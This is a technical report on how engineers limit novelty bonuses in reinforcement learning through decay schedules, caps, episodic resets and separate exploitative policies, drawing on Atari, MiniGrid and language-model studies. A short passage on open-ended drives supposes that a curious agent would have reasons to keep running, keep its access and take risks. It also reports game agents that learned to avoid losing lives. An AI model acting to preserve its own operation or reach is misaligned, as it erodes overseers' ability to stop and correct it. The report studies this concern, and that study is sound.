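# Limiting artificial curiosity from outside: decay schedules, caps and episodic resets on intrinsic rewards

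## What intrinsic rewards are and how they are limited from outside

An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that a reinforcement learning system computes for itself, usually for reaching situations it has rarely met before. Engineers add such rewards to make a system explore. They also commonly limit them by shrinking the reward as training goes on, capping it, wiping the record of what counts as familiar, or turning the reward off. This report examines what those limits achieve, and whether they make a curious system safer or only shift the endless part of its behaviour somewhere else.

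Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error in an environment such as a video game or a maze. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one complete run, such as a single game played until it ends.

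Training aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps further off still counts for about 37% of its face value, and at 0.999 for about 90%.

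### Why engineers pay for novelty

An extrinsic reward is one that comes from the task itself, such as a game score. Learning from it works well when points come often, and badly when they don't. The standard example of a game where it works badly is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent pressing buttons at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and gets out of the first room once every few million. Until it scores, such an agent has nothing to learn from, because every policy it tries gets the same score.

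This also happens outside games. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the training of language models, where the reward is typically zero for every word until the end of the answer, when a checker marks it right or wrong.

The usual remedy is to add a second term to the reward:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The intrinsic reward, or exploration bonus, is high when the agent reaches something new. The bonus coefficient, β, sets how much this reward counts relative to the task's own points. An agent that has never scored can still learn from the bonus. It gets better at reaching new places, some of which may hold points.

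Intrinsic rewards work surprisingly well. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues reported in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) that most published agents averaged close to zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Their own agent, trained with an intrinsic bonus, learned within 50 million frames to move reliably through 15 rooms. Two years later, Burda and colleagues trained agents on novelty alone, without the game's score. These agents consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21.

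However, the extra term means the agent is solving a slightly different problem from the one its designers care about. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a bonus that never goes away may pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the real task. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared many exploration methods and found that intrinsic rewards help a great deal where task rewards are sparse and delayed, but can make results worse in ordinary environments. Both problems concern performance, so engineers have a reason to limit a bonus even if they aren't considering safety.

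### Two measures of novelty

The simplest measure is a count. If the agent has visited a state n times, the bonus is 1/√n:

| Visits (n) | Bonus (1/√n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 |

The bonus uses a square root because the error margin of an estimate based on n samples shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The bonus therefore tracks how unsure the agent should still be about that state. Bellemare and colleagues take this form from Strehl and Littman (2008). They also cite Kolter and Ng, who proved that a bonus which shrinks as fast as 1/n (0.01 at the hundredth visit, compared with 0.1 for 1/√n) cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because it fades before the agent has explored enough.

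Counting visits to each state doesn't work well when states are screen images, since almost no image appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead trained a model that assigns a probability to each image, and calculated a "pseudo-count" from how much that probability rises after the model sees the image once more. If it rises from 1% to 1.98%, the pseudo-count is 1, meaning that the image was nearly new. If it rises from 1% to just 1.01%, the pseudo-count is about 99. Their bonus was 0.05/√(pseudo-count + 0.01), which comes to 0.5 for a wholly new image and about 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100. The 0.01 prevents division by zero and also caps the bonus at 0.5.

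Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two neural networks instead of counts. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second, the predictor, learns to output the same list by training on the screens the agent has seen. The predictor's error is the intrinsic reward. Networks make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the reward is larger for unfamiliar screens. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the intrinsic reward spiked when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. The method averaged 8,152 points on the game, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the intrinsic reward and 4,753 for an average human. On *Pitfall!*, where points are even rarer, the agent found none with or without the intrinsic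 reward.

This bonus also fades, because the predictor keeps improving. People who build exploration methods mostly treat that as a fault, though someone worried about endless curiosity might welcome it. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearing signal as one of the method's two serious drawbacks, and Yuan devotes a section to "vanishing intrinsic rewards" as a problem to solve.

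Both methods are no longer new, but researchers still build on their ideas. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the target and predictor but samples the target's output from a normal distribution, partly to allow analysis of how the reward converges. Yang and colleagues list three recent methods for training language models, two modelled on random network distillation and one on pseudo-counts. They add that most such methods balance intrinsic against extrinsic reward with fixed settings, which may not suit every task or every stage of training.

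### The noisy television

In an older kind of bonus, the agent learns to predict its next observation from its current observation and action, and the prediction error is the reward. This works as long as the world is predictable, because the error falls wherever the agent has been and the agent moves on.

If the maze contains a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next frame, so the error stays high and the reward keeps coming. An agent that maximizes this reward does best by staying in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on curiosity in 1991. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment in a simulated maze and gave the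 agent control of the television. They found that an agent that can produce its own randomness can reward itself without making progress.

The noisy-TV problem can occur without an actual television. Burda and colleagues tested a prediction-error bonus on a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeats the player's last action at random. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because near the doorway it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across, and that uncertainty never went away. It averaged 400 points.

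Random network distillation avoids this trap, at least in principle, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen, and the predictor can learn that output. Exact counts over raw images would not help much, since frames of static hardly ever repeat and n would stay at 1.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate how much prediction error will remain on each transition once the agent has learned all it can. They reward the agent only for the difference between its current error and that estimate. For static, the two are about equal, so the reward falls to roughly zero. In a small grid world that mixed learnable events with pure noise, their agent learned a more accurate model of its world, and learned it faster, than agents using raw prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. They kept the test world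 minimal to isolate the effect of the reward, so it is still unclear how well the method works in a rich environment.

### Hunger, satiation and drives with no end

By contrast, a hungry animal looks for food, eats, and stops, because it has met the need. It has reached satiation, the state in which more of the rewarded thing no longer adds to the agent's reward.

A novelty bonus has something like satiation for each single state, since the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. But the novelty an agent has already collected doesn't reduce the bonus for the next new state. As one state becomes familiar, the agent moves on to a less familiar one, and it runs out of novelty only if the environment does. The noisy television never stops producing novelty, and the agent can keep collecting it without moving. This is open-endedness, meaning that there is no point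 at which more of what the agent pursues stops being worth something to it.

This creates a safety worry. If more novelty is always worth something to an agent, the agent always loses something by stopping. A capable agent with such a drive would have a standing reason to keep running, keep its access to new places, and accept risks to reach what it has not yet seen, even if nobody designed it to do so.

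In their study of pure curiosity, Burda and colleagues gave game-playing agents no score and no signal that an episode had ended, yet the agents learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict and which therefore earned them almost no intrinsic reward. Agents trained with random network distillation often sought out danger once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. They would repeatedly jump over a moving skull or step between laser gates. Burda and colleagues guess that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

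Self-preservation and risk-taking both appeared in Atari games, although nobody rewarded either behavior directly. Losing a life in a game harms nobody, and this behavior is very different from a system resisting being switched off.

### Limiting the price and not the measure

Engineers limit these bonuses from outside in four ways. A decay schedule lowers the bonus coefficient as training goes on. Yuan describes the rule β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ, which halves the coefficient about every 69,000 steps when κ is 0.00001. A cap sets a maximum on the bonus or on part of it. The Never Give Up reward design, for example, clips one of its two factors. An episodic reset empties the agent's novelty memory at the start of each episode, so that familiar states count as new again. Engineers can also switch the bonus off by setting its coefficient to zero, either for a policy that trains without it or for the final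 evaluation.

Limiting an intrinsic reward from outside here means changing how much reward the agent receives for novelty without changing how novelty is measured. Suppose an agent has visited a state four times, so its count bonus is 0.5. With a scaling coefficient β of 0.2, the agent receives 0.1 for going there. If an engineer cuts β to 0.02, the agent receives 0.01, but the count is still four and the measured novelty is still 0.5.

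Other limits are built into the reward signal itself. Bhaskara and Wang change what counts as worth learning, so static stops earning a reward because there is nothing left to learn from it. Caron and colleagues prove that a bonus based on how much each observation teaches the agent about its environment falls to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain, which is closer to satiety than an external limit is.

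The episodic reset fits the distinction less neatly than the others because it erases the record from which the agent computes novelty. It still counts as external because the erasure follows a schedule set by the engineer and doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. The rule for measuring novelty also stays the same.

There are four main views of what such limits can do. The most relaxed is that exploration bonuses are temporary aids that a schedule can remove once the agent has learned its task. Others would keep novelty rewards permanently and contain them with caps, resets and separate policies. A stricter view is that adjusting the size of the reward is not enough, and engineers must rebuild it so that it cannot distort the final policy. The last view is that exploration will come back whatever happens to the bonus, because information helps an agent get almost anything else.

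## The view that exploration bonuses are temporary and can be scheduled away

The case for phasing out an exploration bonus on a schedule is that an agent needs it only to reach its first points. Once the agent scores regularly, it can learn the rest from the task's own reward.

Leaving the bonus on can also do harm. Suppose an agent stands one step from the exit of a maze, where it would earn 1 point and end the episode. It could first wander for 20 steps through places it has visited about a hundred times each, where the count bonus is 0.1β per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted value of the exit reward by about 0.18, while the wandering earns about 1.8β. So the agent wanders only if β is above about 0.1. This is a small example of the bias that Caron and colleagues warn about, and lowering β far enough removes it.

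Ma (2022), in *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, proves a general version for a related bonus, which pays the agent for acting unpredictably and not for reaching new states. Adding the bonus changes the best achievable return by at most

γ/(1 − γ) · β · C

where C is the largest bonus available in one step. With γ at 0.99, the first factor is 99. If C is 1, a coefficient of 0.01 can shift the return by up to 0.99, and a coefficient of 0.0001 by less than 0.01. The possible distortion shrinks in proportion to β and disappears when β reaches zero. Much the same reasoning works for any novelty bonus with a maximum size.

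Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, found that a count bonus needed a schedule even though it shrinks with each visit. They trained agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes that the program redraws for every episode. The agents kept meeting unfamiliar views, so the bonus fell only slowly. Fu and colleagues therefore also lowered the bonus's weight, β, so that the task's reward would dominate later in training.

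### How a schedule lowers the coefficient

Three formulas are common. In each, β₀ is the starting coefficient, t is the number of steps so far and T is the planned length of training.

Linear: β = β₀(1 − t/T)

Exponential (the rule Yuan describes): β = β₀(1 − κ)ᵗ

Cosine: β = β_min + ½(β₀ − β_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

The cosine formula includes a floor, β_min, which engineers can set to zero. Take a training run of 10 million steps that starts with β at 0.1. Let the floor be zero, and choose κ = 0.00000046 so that the exponential schedule ends at 1% of its starting value:

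| Point in training | Linear | Exponential | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| One quarter | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Midpoint | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Three quarters | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| End | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

The exponential schedule has removed nine tenths of the bonus by the midpoint, but it never quite reaches zero. The linear and cosine schedules agree at the midpoint, though the cosine keeps β higher before it and lower after it. (How much bonus an agent collects in total while β falls is a separate question.)

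### Choosing the rate

The bonus can decay too quickly or too slowly. Fu and colleagues tested several values of κ in the exponential formula on a maze of twelve rooms. At κ = 0.000001, which halves β about every 690,000 steps, the bonus could become tiny before the agent first found the goal, and the agent then sometimes had trouble learning anything. At κ = 0.0000005, which halves β about every 1.4 million steps, the bonus was still large late in training. The agent focused less on the task's reward and could take longer to settle on a good policy.

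Those rates differ by only a factor of two. Across all their mazes, the values of κ that Fu and colleagues set by hand differed by a factor of thirty. The fastest rate halved β about every 460,000 steps and the slowest about every 14 million. On the hardest maze, their agent needed up to 70 million steps to get close to the best score. At the fastest rate, the bonus there would have shrunk to a thousandth of its starting size within the first 5 million steps.

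The main objection to this approach is that a schedule depends on how many steps have passed, which is poor evidence of whether exploration is finished. Fu and colleagues could pick a decay rate for each maze because they could run the maze again. Someone who trains an agent only once, in an unmapped environment, has to guess. On *Pitfall!*, the agent with random network distillation never scored a point, so any schedule would have run out without the agent learning anything about how to earn points. A schedule can also end too early if the environment changes. If a door opens after β has reached zero, the agent gets no bonus for looking behind it.

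A defender of schedules could reply that the two mistakes aren't equally bad. In the twelve-room maze, fading too fast could ruin a run, while fading too slowly only delayed it. So an engineer who is unsure should fade slowly and accept the extra computing time. That seems right for performance, but the agent then spends most of its training with the bonus on, and a run that stops early produces an agent whose bonus was never removed.

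### Letting a search find the schedule

Another remedy is to let a program look for a good schedule. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) did this in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with four evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate schedules, keep the better ones and vary them.

Each candidate set the weights of three extra rewards throughout training. The first rewarded the agent for any action that changed its position, its direction or what it was carrying. The second was the 1/√n novelty bonus, and the third rewarded the agent for being near the goal. Each weight's schedule could change slope at five points in training, so a candidate was a list of 15 numbers. The task's own reward stayed at full strength throughout. To score a candidate, the program trained an agent from scratch with those weights and then measured only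 its task reward. The best candidate from each search was then used in ten training runs with different random seeds.

In every schedule that the searches found, novelty had the largest weight at the start. That fits the idea that bonuses matter most early on. The later parts of the schedules fit it less well:

| Task | Later course of the schedule | Mean task score |
|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | shifts from novelty to nearness in the last third (one search) | 0.744 |
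| Key and locked door | ends with novelty on top (three searches) | 0.672 to 0.730 |
| Key and locked door | no extra rewards | 0.668 |
| Corridor of three rooms | shifts from novelty to nearness (two searches) | 0.902 and 0.755 |
| Corridor of three rooms | novelty stays on top (two searches) | 0.266 each |
| Corridor of three rooms | no extra rewards | 0.871 |

The best schedule on both tasks shifted away from novelty. In the corridor task, agents whose schedule kept novelty dominant scored zero in seven of ten runs. But the gaps between the best schedules and no extra rewards are small compared with the spread between runs, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did no significance tests. The searches on the corridor task found their best score in the first random batch of candidates, so evolution did not improve on it.

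It is also hard to tell from these results whether the bonus as a whole faded, because the published curves show each reward's share of the total weight, which can stay high while the total shrinks or grows. A reward with a large weight may also contribute little to the bonus. In a state the agent has visited 10,000 times, the novelty bonus is 0.01, while the reward for moving is still 1. So even if a schedule ends with novelty weighted most heavily, most of the bonus may come from something else.

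Schedules designed by hand did much worse. Equal fixed weights scored zero on both tasks, and so did an order modelled on child development, which went from causing effects to novelty to chasing rewards. A bad schedule can be worse than no bonus. The search doesn't really answer the objection about clocks, because it gets its information from earlier runs. With 12 candidates over 15 generations, it needs about 180 complete training runs, all on the same task.

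### Fixed, fading and adaptive coefficients

A coefficient could instead adapt to the agent's experience. In *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning*, Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser (2022) compared adaptive coefficients with fixed and decaying ones on five MiniGrid tasks that agents fail without a bonus. They tested bonuses based on visit counts, random network distillation, and RIDE. RIDE rewards actions that change the agent's learned representation of its surroundings, and gives a smaller bonus for states the agent has already visited in the current episode.

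Their fading coefficient followed an S-shaped curve. With a starting value of 0.05 and their middle setting for steepness, it is still about 0.048 after a quarter of training and 0.035 at the midpoint. It then drops to about 0.004 at three quarters and ends at 0.0005.

Their adaptive rule was

β = β₀ · min(G/H, 1)

where G is the total bonus in the latest batch of experience and H is the average over all batches so far. If the agent usually collects 10 and this time collects 6, β falls to 60% of its starting value. If it collects 15, β stays at β₀. The rule thus cuts the price of novelty when the agent is going over familiar ground.

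At the beginning of training, almost everything is new and the bonuses are large. Those early batches keep the rule's average high for a long time, so later batches have low bonuses by comparison and β drops too soon. Andres and colleagues suspected that this was why RIDE failed one task under the adaptive rule. When they averaged only the last 1,000 batches instead, RIDE solved the task.

The table gives some of their results, in millions of steps until the agent reached the best possible average score. Each figure comes from three runs.

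| Task and bonus | Fixed | Fading | Adaptive | Adaptive, last 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven small rooms, RIDE | 2.49 | 5.20 | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| Seven large rooms, counts | over 30 | over 30 | 24.23 | 23.63 |
| Seven large rooms, RIDE | 4.00 | 3.73 | over 30 | 3.88 |
| Key corridor, counts | over 30 | 22.91 | over 30 | over 30 |
| Key corridor, random network distillation | 10.83 | 9.24 | 6.02 | 7.47 |
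| Key corridor, RIDE | 6.63 | 6.42 | 5.93 | 4.70 |
| Obstructed maze, RIDE | 30.88 | 29.27 | 27.65 | 28.00 |

Andres and colleagues also tried training several agents with different fixed coefficients, which mostly did worse. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and bonus, at least one scheme solved the task. Of those 12, the single fixed coefficient was fastest in two, the fading one in two and an adaptive one in eight. They conclude that adaptive rules are the most promising, and that a fading coefficient works well but depends more on settings that suit the task.

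The evidence for fading is weaker than it looks. If the curve ran over the full budget of 20 to 50 million steps, β was still within about 5% of its starting value when RIDE solved the small rooms, the large rooms and the key corridor. Fading therefore can't explain much of the difference from a fixed coefficient in those rows, including the jump from 2.49 to 5.20. With only three runs per figure, chance is a more likely explanation. Fading could have mattered more in the obstructed maze, where it helped slightly, and for counts in the key corridor, where it turned a failure into a success.

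A permanent bonus can distort the final policy, as the maze example shows, but a small one often won't. With RIDE and a fixed coefficient, the agents reached the best possible score on all five tasks while the bonus was still on. In Ma's small test on two simulated robots, letting the coefficient decay worked better than keeping it constant, but a small constant coefficient also did well.

The adaptive rule also depends on how well the bonus measures novelty. If random static counts as novel, an agent in front of a noisy television collects about the same bonus in every batch, so G/H stays near 1 and β stays at its maximum. The rule therefore works when novelty runs down but not in this case, where an outside limit is most needed.

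### Tying the bonus to the task's reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the bonus according to how the agent is doing on the task. Its method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization, trains one policy on the task's reward alone and another on the task's reward plus the bonus. The second policy must do as well on the task as the best policy trained on the task's reward alone.

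The mixed policy maximizes

(1 + α) · r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic

where α is a number that the method adjusts during training. When the mixed policy scores worse on the task than the task-only policy, α goes up. When it scores better, α goes down. Only the ratio between the two rewards matters to the agent, so the bonus has an effective weight of 1/(1 + α). That weight is 1 when α is 0, one half when α is 1, and a tenth when α is 9.

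On a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, the task-only policy and the mixed policy both score nothing at first. As long as there is no gap between them, the method doesn't reduce the bonus. Once the task-only policy pulls ahead, the bonus is evidently lowering the score, and the method shrinks it. If the mixed policy later finds something better, the bonus can grow again, which no ordinary decay schedule allows. This method answers the objection to clock-based schedules best, since it checks whether exploration is still worth the points it loses.

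However, the mixed policy is compared with a task-only policy that is still learning. If the task-only policy is stuck on a poor solution, the mixed policy only has to match that. The constraint also protects only the score, so an agent that can seek novelty without losing points satisfies it, and the bonus can stay on forever. This is a safety gap, because much of what an agent might do out of curiosity (e.g. entering places unrelated to its job) may not lower its score.

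A fixed schedule has one advantage here, which is that it lowers β by a time the engineer chose, whatever the agent does. Under both the adaptive rule and the constraint, the agent's behaviour helps determine how strongly novelty is rewarded.

### Bonuses that stay on in language-model training

Recent work on language models moves further from the idea that a bonus should end. Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to prove mathematical theorems using a textbook. The model could view the table of contents, search the book and read sections. A correct proof earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the model had successfully used the book at least once, and a wrong proof earned −1.

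The bonus followed a cosine schedule from 1 down to a floor of 0.25 over 50 training steps, so a correct proof that used the book earned a reward of 2 at the start, 1.625 halfway and 1.25 at the end. The bonus starts large because a model unused to the book tools may avoid them. Kong and colleagues keep the floor because they want the model to keep consulting the book even as it gets better at solving problems unaided and has less reason to look anything up.

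Their experiments justify this worry. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts that used the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. Adding the bonus raised book use to 79.9% of attempts and accuracy to 77.0%. The full method, which also gave less credit to redundant lookups, reached 79.5% accuracy and used the book in 58.4% of attempts. The gains over training on correctness alone were largest in probability and statistics, which were not included in the training problems.

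Kong and colleagues compared the bonus with no bonus, but didn't compare the floor with letting the bonus fall to zero, so their results support the bonus more than the floor. The bonus is also an exploration bonus in a looser sense than those in games, because it doesn't shrink as the book becomes familiar. It rewards a habit they want the finished model to have, and if that is the aim, there is no reason for the bonus to be temporary.

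Even a low floor can have a strong effect, because this kind of training compares answers with each other. The model writes eight answers to the same problem, and training favours those that score above the average of the others. Suppose all eight are correct and four of them used the book. Without a bonus, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. With a bonus of 0.25, the four that used the book score about 0.14 above the average of the others, and the other four score about 0.14 below it. The model then learns only to open the book. Groups in which every answer is correct become more common as the model improves.

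Many versions of this training also divide by the spread of scores within the group. When every answer is correct, that division cancels the bonus's coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.01 has the same effect as a coefficient of 1 until it reaches exactly zero. A decay schedule copied from game-playing agents could therefore do almost nothing on such problems until its last step.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, avoid this by adding their novelty bonus after the division. They also use no schedule. Their bonus is

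1 − (similarity to the closest earlier answer)

and only correct answers receive it. The method compares answers by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest predecessor earns 0.2, and a close paraphrase at 0.98 earns 0.02. A wrong answer earns nothing, however original it is.

Another way to stop novelty from competing with the task is to give the bonus only for correct answers. The model then can't gain from novel wrong answers, so there is less need to remove the bonus later. But this reverses the bonus's original role, which was to encourage exploration before the first success. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets no bonus, so Hu and colleagues need a second technique that restarts the model from a promising part of a failed attempt.

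Using both techniques instead of ordinary training raised a small model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 52.0%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 tries from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone accounted for about four points of improvement on each measure.

The size of the bonus still mattered. Hu and colleagues used the restarting technique in every run and got 48.0% accuracy with no novelty bonus, 52.0% with a coefficient of 1, and 41.6% with a coefficient of 5. So a bonus given only for correct answers can still lower accuracy if it is too large, though at the right size it was useful throughout training.

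## Keeping novelty rewards but capping, resetting and separating them

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a vanishing exploration bonus as a defect. Once a state stops being novel, the agent earns no bonus for returning to it, even if that state is the only way into an area it has barely seen. Once everything within reach is familiar, the agent falls back on random actions. Engineers can avoid this only by matching how fast the bonus fades to how fast the agent learns, and the decay rates that Fu and colleagues tried in their twelve-room maze show how hard that is.

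The Never Give Up design therefore keeps the bonus on throughout training. It caps one part of the bonus, empties the novelty memory at the start of every episode, and trains a separate policy that gets no bonus. An agent with this reward would still earn a bonus for looking behind a door that opens late in training, when a decaying bonus would already have run out.

### Building the Never Give Up reward

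The calculation starts by turning each screen into a short list of numbers, called the controllable state. The neural network that produces this list learns by guessing, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent took between them. The network keeps track of whatever the agent's actions change, because that helps with the guess, and can leave out things that don't help, such as passing cars and pedestrians. Without this step, the agent would keep getting novelty rewards for watching a busy street, just as it would for watching a noisy television.

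Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. There was no task reward, and walking into a wall ended the episode. Their agent explored each new maze branch by branch, often backtracking a few dozen steps to reach an unexplored part. An agent with random network distillation learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore, because moving back and forth between two squares kept producing new colour patterns. An agent whose controllable states came from an untrained network failed in the same way. Random network distillation should in principle resist a noisy television, but similar randomness can still keep an agent that uses it from exploring.

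Next, the agent compares the current controllable state with all those it has stored since the episode began. It finds the ten nearest and gives each one a similarity score:

K = ε / (d²/m + ε)

Here d is the distance between the two states, m is a running average of such squared distances, and ε is a small constant, 0.001. An identical state scores 1, and a state at the average distance scores about 0.001. The sum of the ten scores is therefore a rough count of earlier visits, and the reward for episodic novelty (newness relative to the current episode) is

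r_episodic = 1 / (√(sum of the ten scores) + 0.001)

This is the count bonus 1/√n again, except that n goes back to zero in every episode.

The last step brings in life-long novelty, which is newness relative to all training so far. It uses the prediction error from random network distillation:

α = 1 + (error − average error) / (standard deviation of the error)

r_intrinsic = r_episodic · min{max{α, 1}, L}, with L = 5

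The multiplier equals α as long as α lies between 1 and 5. Anything lower becomes 1 and anything higher becomes 5. Suppose the agent reaches a state that closely matches four others from the same episode, so that its count is 4. The table shows what the state pays early in training, when it is very unfamiliar, and much later:

| | Early in training | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Count in this episode | 4 | 4 |
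| Episodic reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| α | 12 | below 1 |
| Multiplier after clipping | 5 | 1 |
| Intrinsic reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Amount added to the task reward at β = 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

### A floor as well as a ceiling

The multiplier can't fall below 1, so the reward never disappears, however many episodes the agent has spent in the same place. The state in the example still gives a reward of 0.5 when its count reaches 4 in a new episode, and more on earlier visits in that episode. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues intended this, and note that a state the agent has visited thousands of times can give the same episodic reward as a completely new one.

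L also limits the reward less than it appears to, because it caps only the multiplier. A state whose ten nearest neighbours all lie at the average distance has an episodic reward of about 10. With a multiplier of 5 and β at 0.3, the agent receives about 15, twenty times the 0.75 in the example. The only limit on the episodic reward is the 0.001 in its denominator, which keeps it from exceeding 1,000.

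Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues capped the multiplier at L because training on *Montezuma's Revenge* was unstable without a cap, and safety played no part in their choice of L either. The highest cap they tried, 10, seemed to work best on that game, while the cap made little difference on *Pitfall!* They used 5 for all their main experiments.

The paper's appendix contains another limit, which sets the episodic reward to zero if its denominator exceeds 8. This would have produced real satiation within an episode, but ten similarity scores of at most 1 each can't push the denominator above √10 + 0.001, or about 3.16. Unless the code differed from the printed algorithm and settings, the rule never applied. After ten visits to the same state, every further visit in that episode still earns a reward of about 0.32. At β = 0.3 and with a multiplier of 1, an agent that stands still receives about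 0.095 per step until the episode ends. An ordinary count bonus would drop below 0.32 after ten visits and keep falling.

### Emptying the memory

The reset encourages the agent to cross familiar areas. In a game that always restarts in the same room, the agent must pass through old rooms to reach new ones. A bonus based only on life-long novelty gives it almost no reward along the way. After a reset, every room on the route gives a reward again, but the reward for staying in any one room gradually falls to the floor of 0.32.

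It also makes the reward harder to predict, because the reward for a state now depends on where the agent has been since the episode began, which the current screen doesn't show. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore gave the network a memory that lasts for the whole episode and added the latest intrinsic reward to the network's inputs.

The novelty memory holds 30,000 states and deletes the oldest ones when it is full. It never filled up in the Atari experiments, where an episode lasts at most 30 minutes of game time, or 27,000 steps. If an agent ran for months without a break, any place it had not visited in the last 30,000 steps would count as new again, so the memory would gradually reset even if no episode ever ended.

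Engineers can also reset the memory less often. In one experiment on *Montezuma's Revenge*, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues emptied it only after every third episode. They replaced the learned controllable state with a hand-made one that listed the agent's position, room, level and number of keys. Each key opens one door and earns 300 points, but an agent needs two keys at the end of the level, so opening the nearest doors can block its progress. Because repeating an earlier episode now earned less intrinsic reward, the agent tried a different combination of keys and doors each time. It averaged 14,660 points in the first episode after a reset and 34,040 in the third. The agent didn't show this behaviour with learned controllable states.

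At the other extreme, the record never resets. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) describes agents that explore web applications and earn a reward only when an action runs code that no earlier action has run. The record survives when the browser goes back to the start page, so the reward runs out once the agent has triggered all the code it can reach. Crossing familiar ground earns no reward, but the method trains on every step of an episode up to the last one that did, including the familiar steps that led to the discovery.

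The better kind of record depends partly on how much episodes have in common. If the program generates a new maze for each episode, knowing which squares the agent visited in the last maze is of little use in the next, so a reset loses little useful information. According to *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), earlier research found that episodic bonuses are especially effective in such cases. In the paper's own experiments, agents that learned a series of tasks received an episodic count bonus, but the extra exploration didn't help consistently. In an environment that stays the same, a reset discards accurate information about what the agent has already seen.

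### Thirty-two policies and an off switch

If the bonus never vanishes, it will always influence the policy that trains on it. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept this and add that the resulting behaviour is hard to turn off, so they train 32 policies at the same time, each with its own value of β. A single neural network represents all of them, and an extra input specifies which policy to follow. Policy 0, the exploitative policy, has β = 0, so it learns from the task's reward alone. Engineers switch exploration off by selecting it.

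The other values of β rise along an S-shaped curve to 0.3. Ten of the 32 policies have a β below 0.01 and eleven have one above 0.29, so most are near one end of the range. The policies also differ in how far they look ahead. The exploitative policy has a discount factor of 0.997, and the most exploratory one has 0.99. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 41% of its value for the exploitative policy but only 5% for the exploratory one. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues chose the lower figure because novelty rewards arrive at every step, so the exploratory policy has less need to plan far ahead. The lower discount factor also limits how much distant novelty influences that policy.

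One policy with the bonus and one without might seem to be enough. The table shows the exploitative policy's average score for different family sizes on three games where points are rare:

| Number of policies | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Private Eye* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,100 | −2 | 40,600 |
| 8 | 7,800 | −2 | 38,500 |
| 16 | 9,500 | 5,000 | 52,000 |
| 32 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

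On *Pitfall!*, the exploitative policy made no progress without many intermediate policies. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that the most exploratory and most exploitative policies can behave very differently, and that a gradual series of policies between them makes training more efficient.

In these runs, each policy learned only from experience that it had collected itself. The exploitative policy on *Pitfall!* must therefore have picked up its skill through the network's shared weights, since the same algorithm trained without any bonus never scored there. When the policies also shared their experience, average results on the three games got slightly worse. So the policy with the bonus switched off still uses a network that novelty helped to train. (Whether it also behaves like an explorer is a separate question.)

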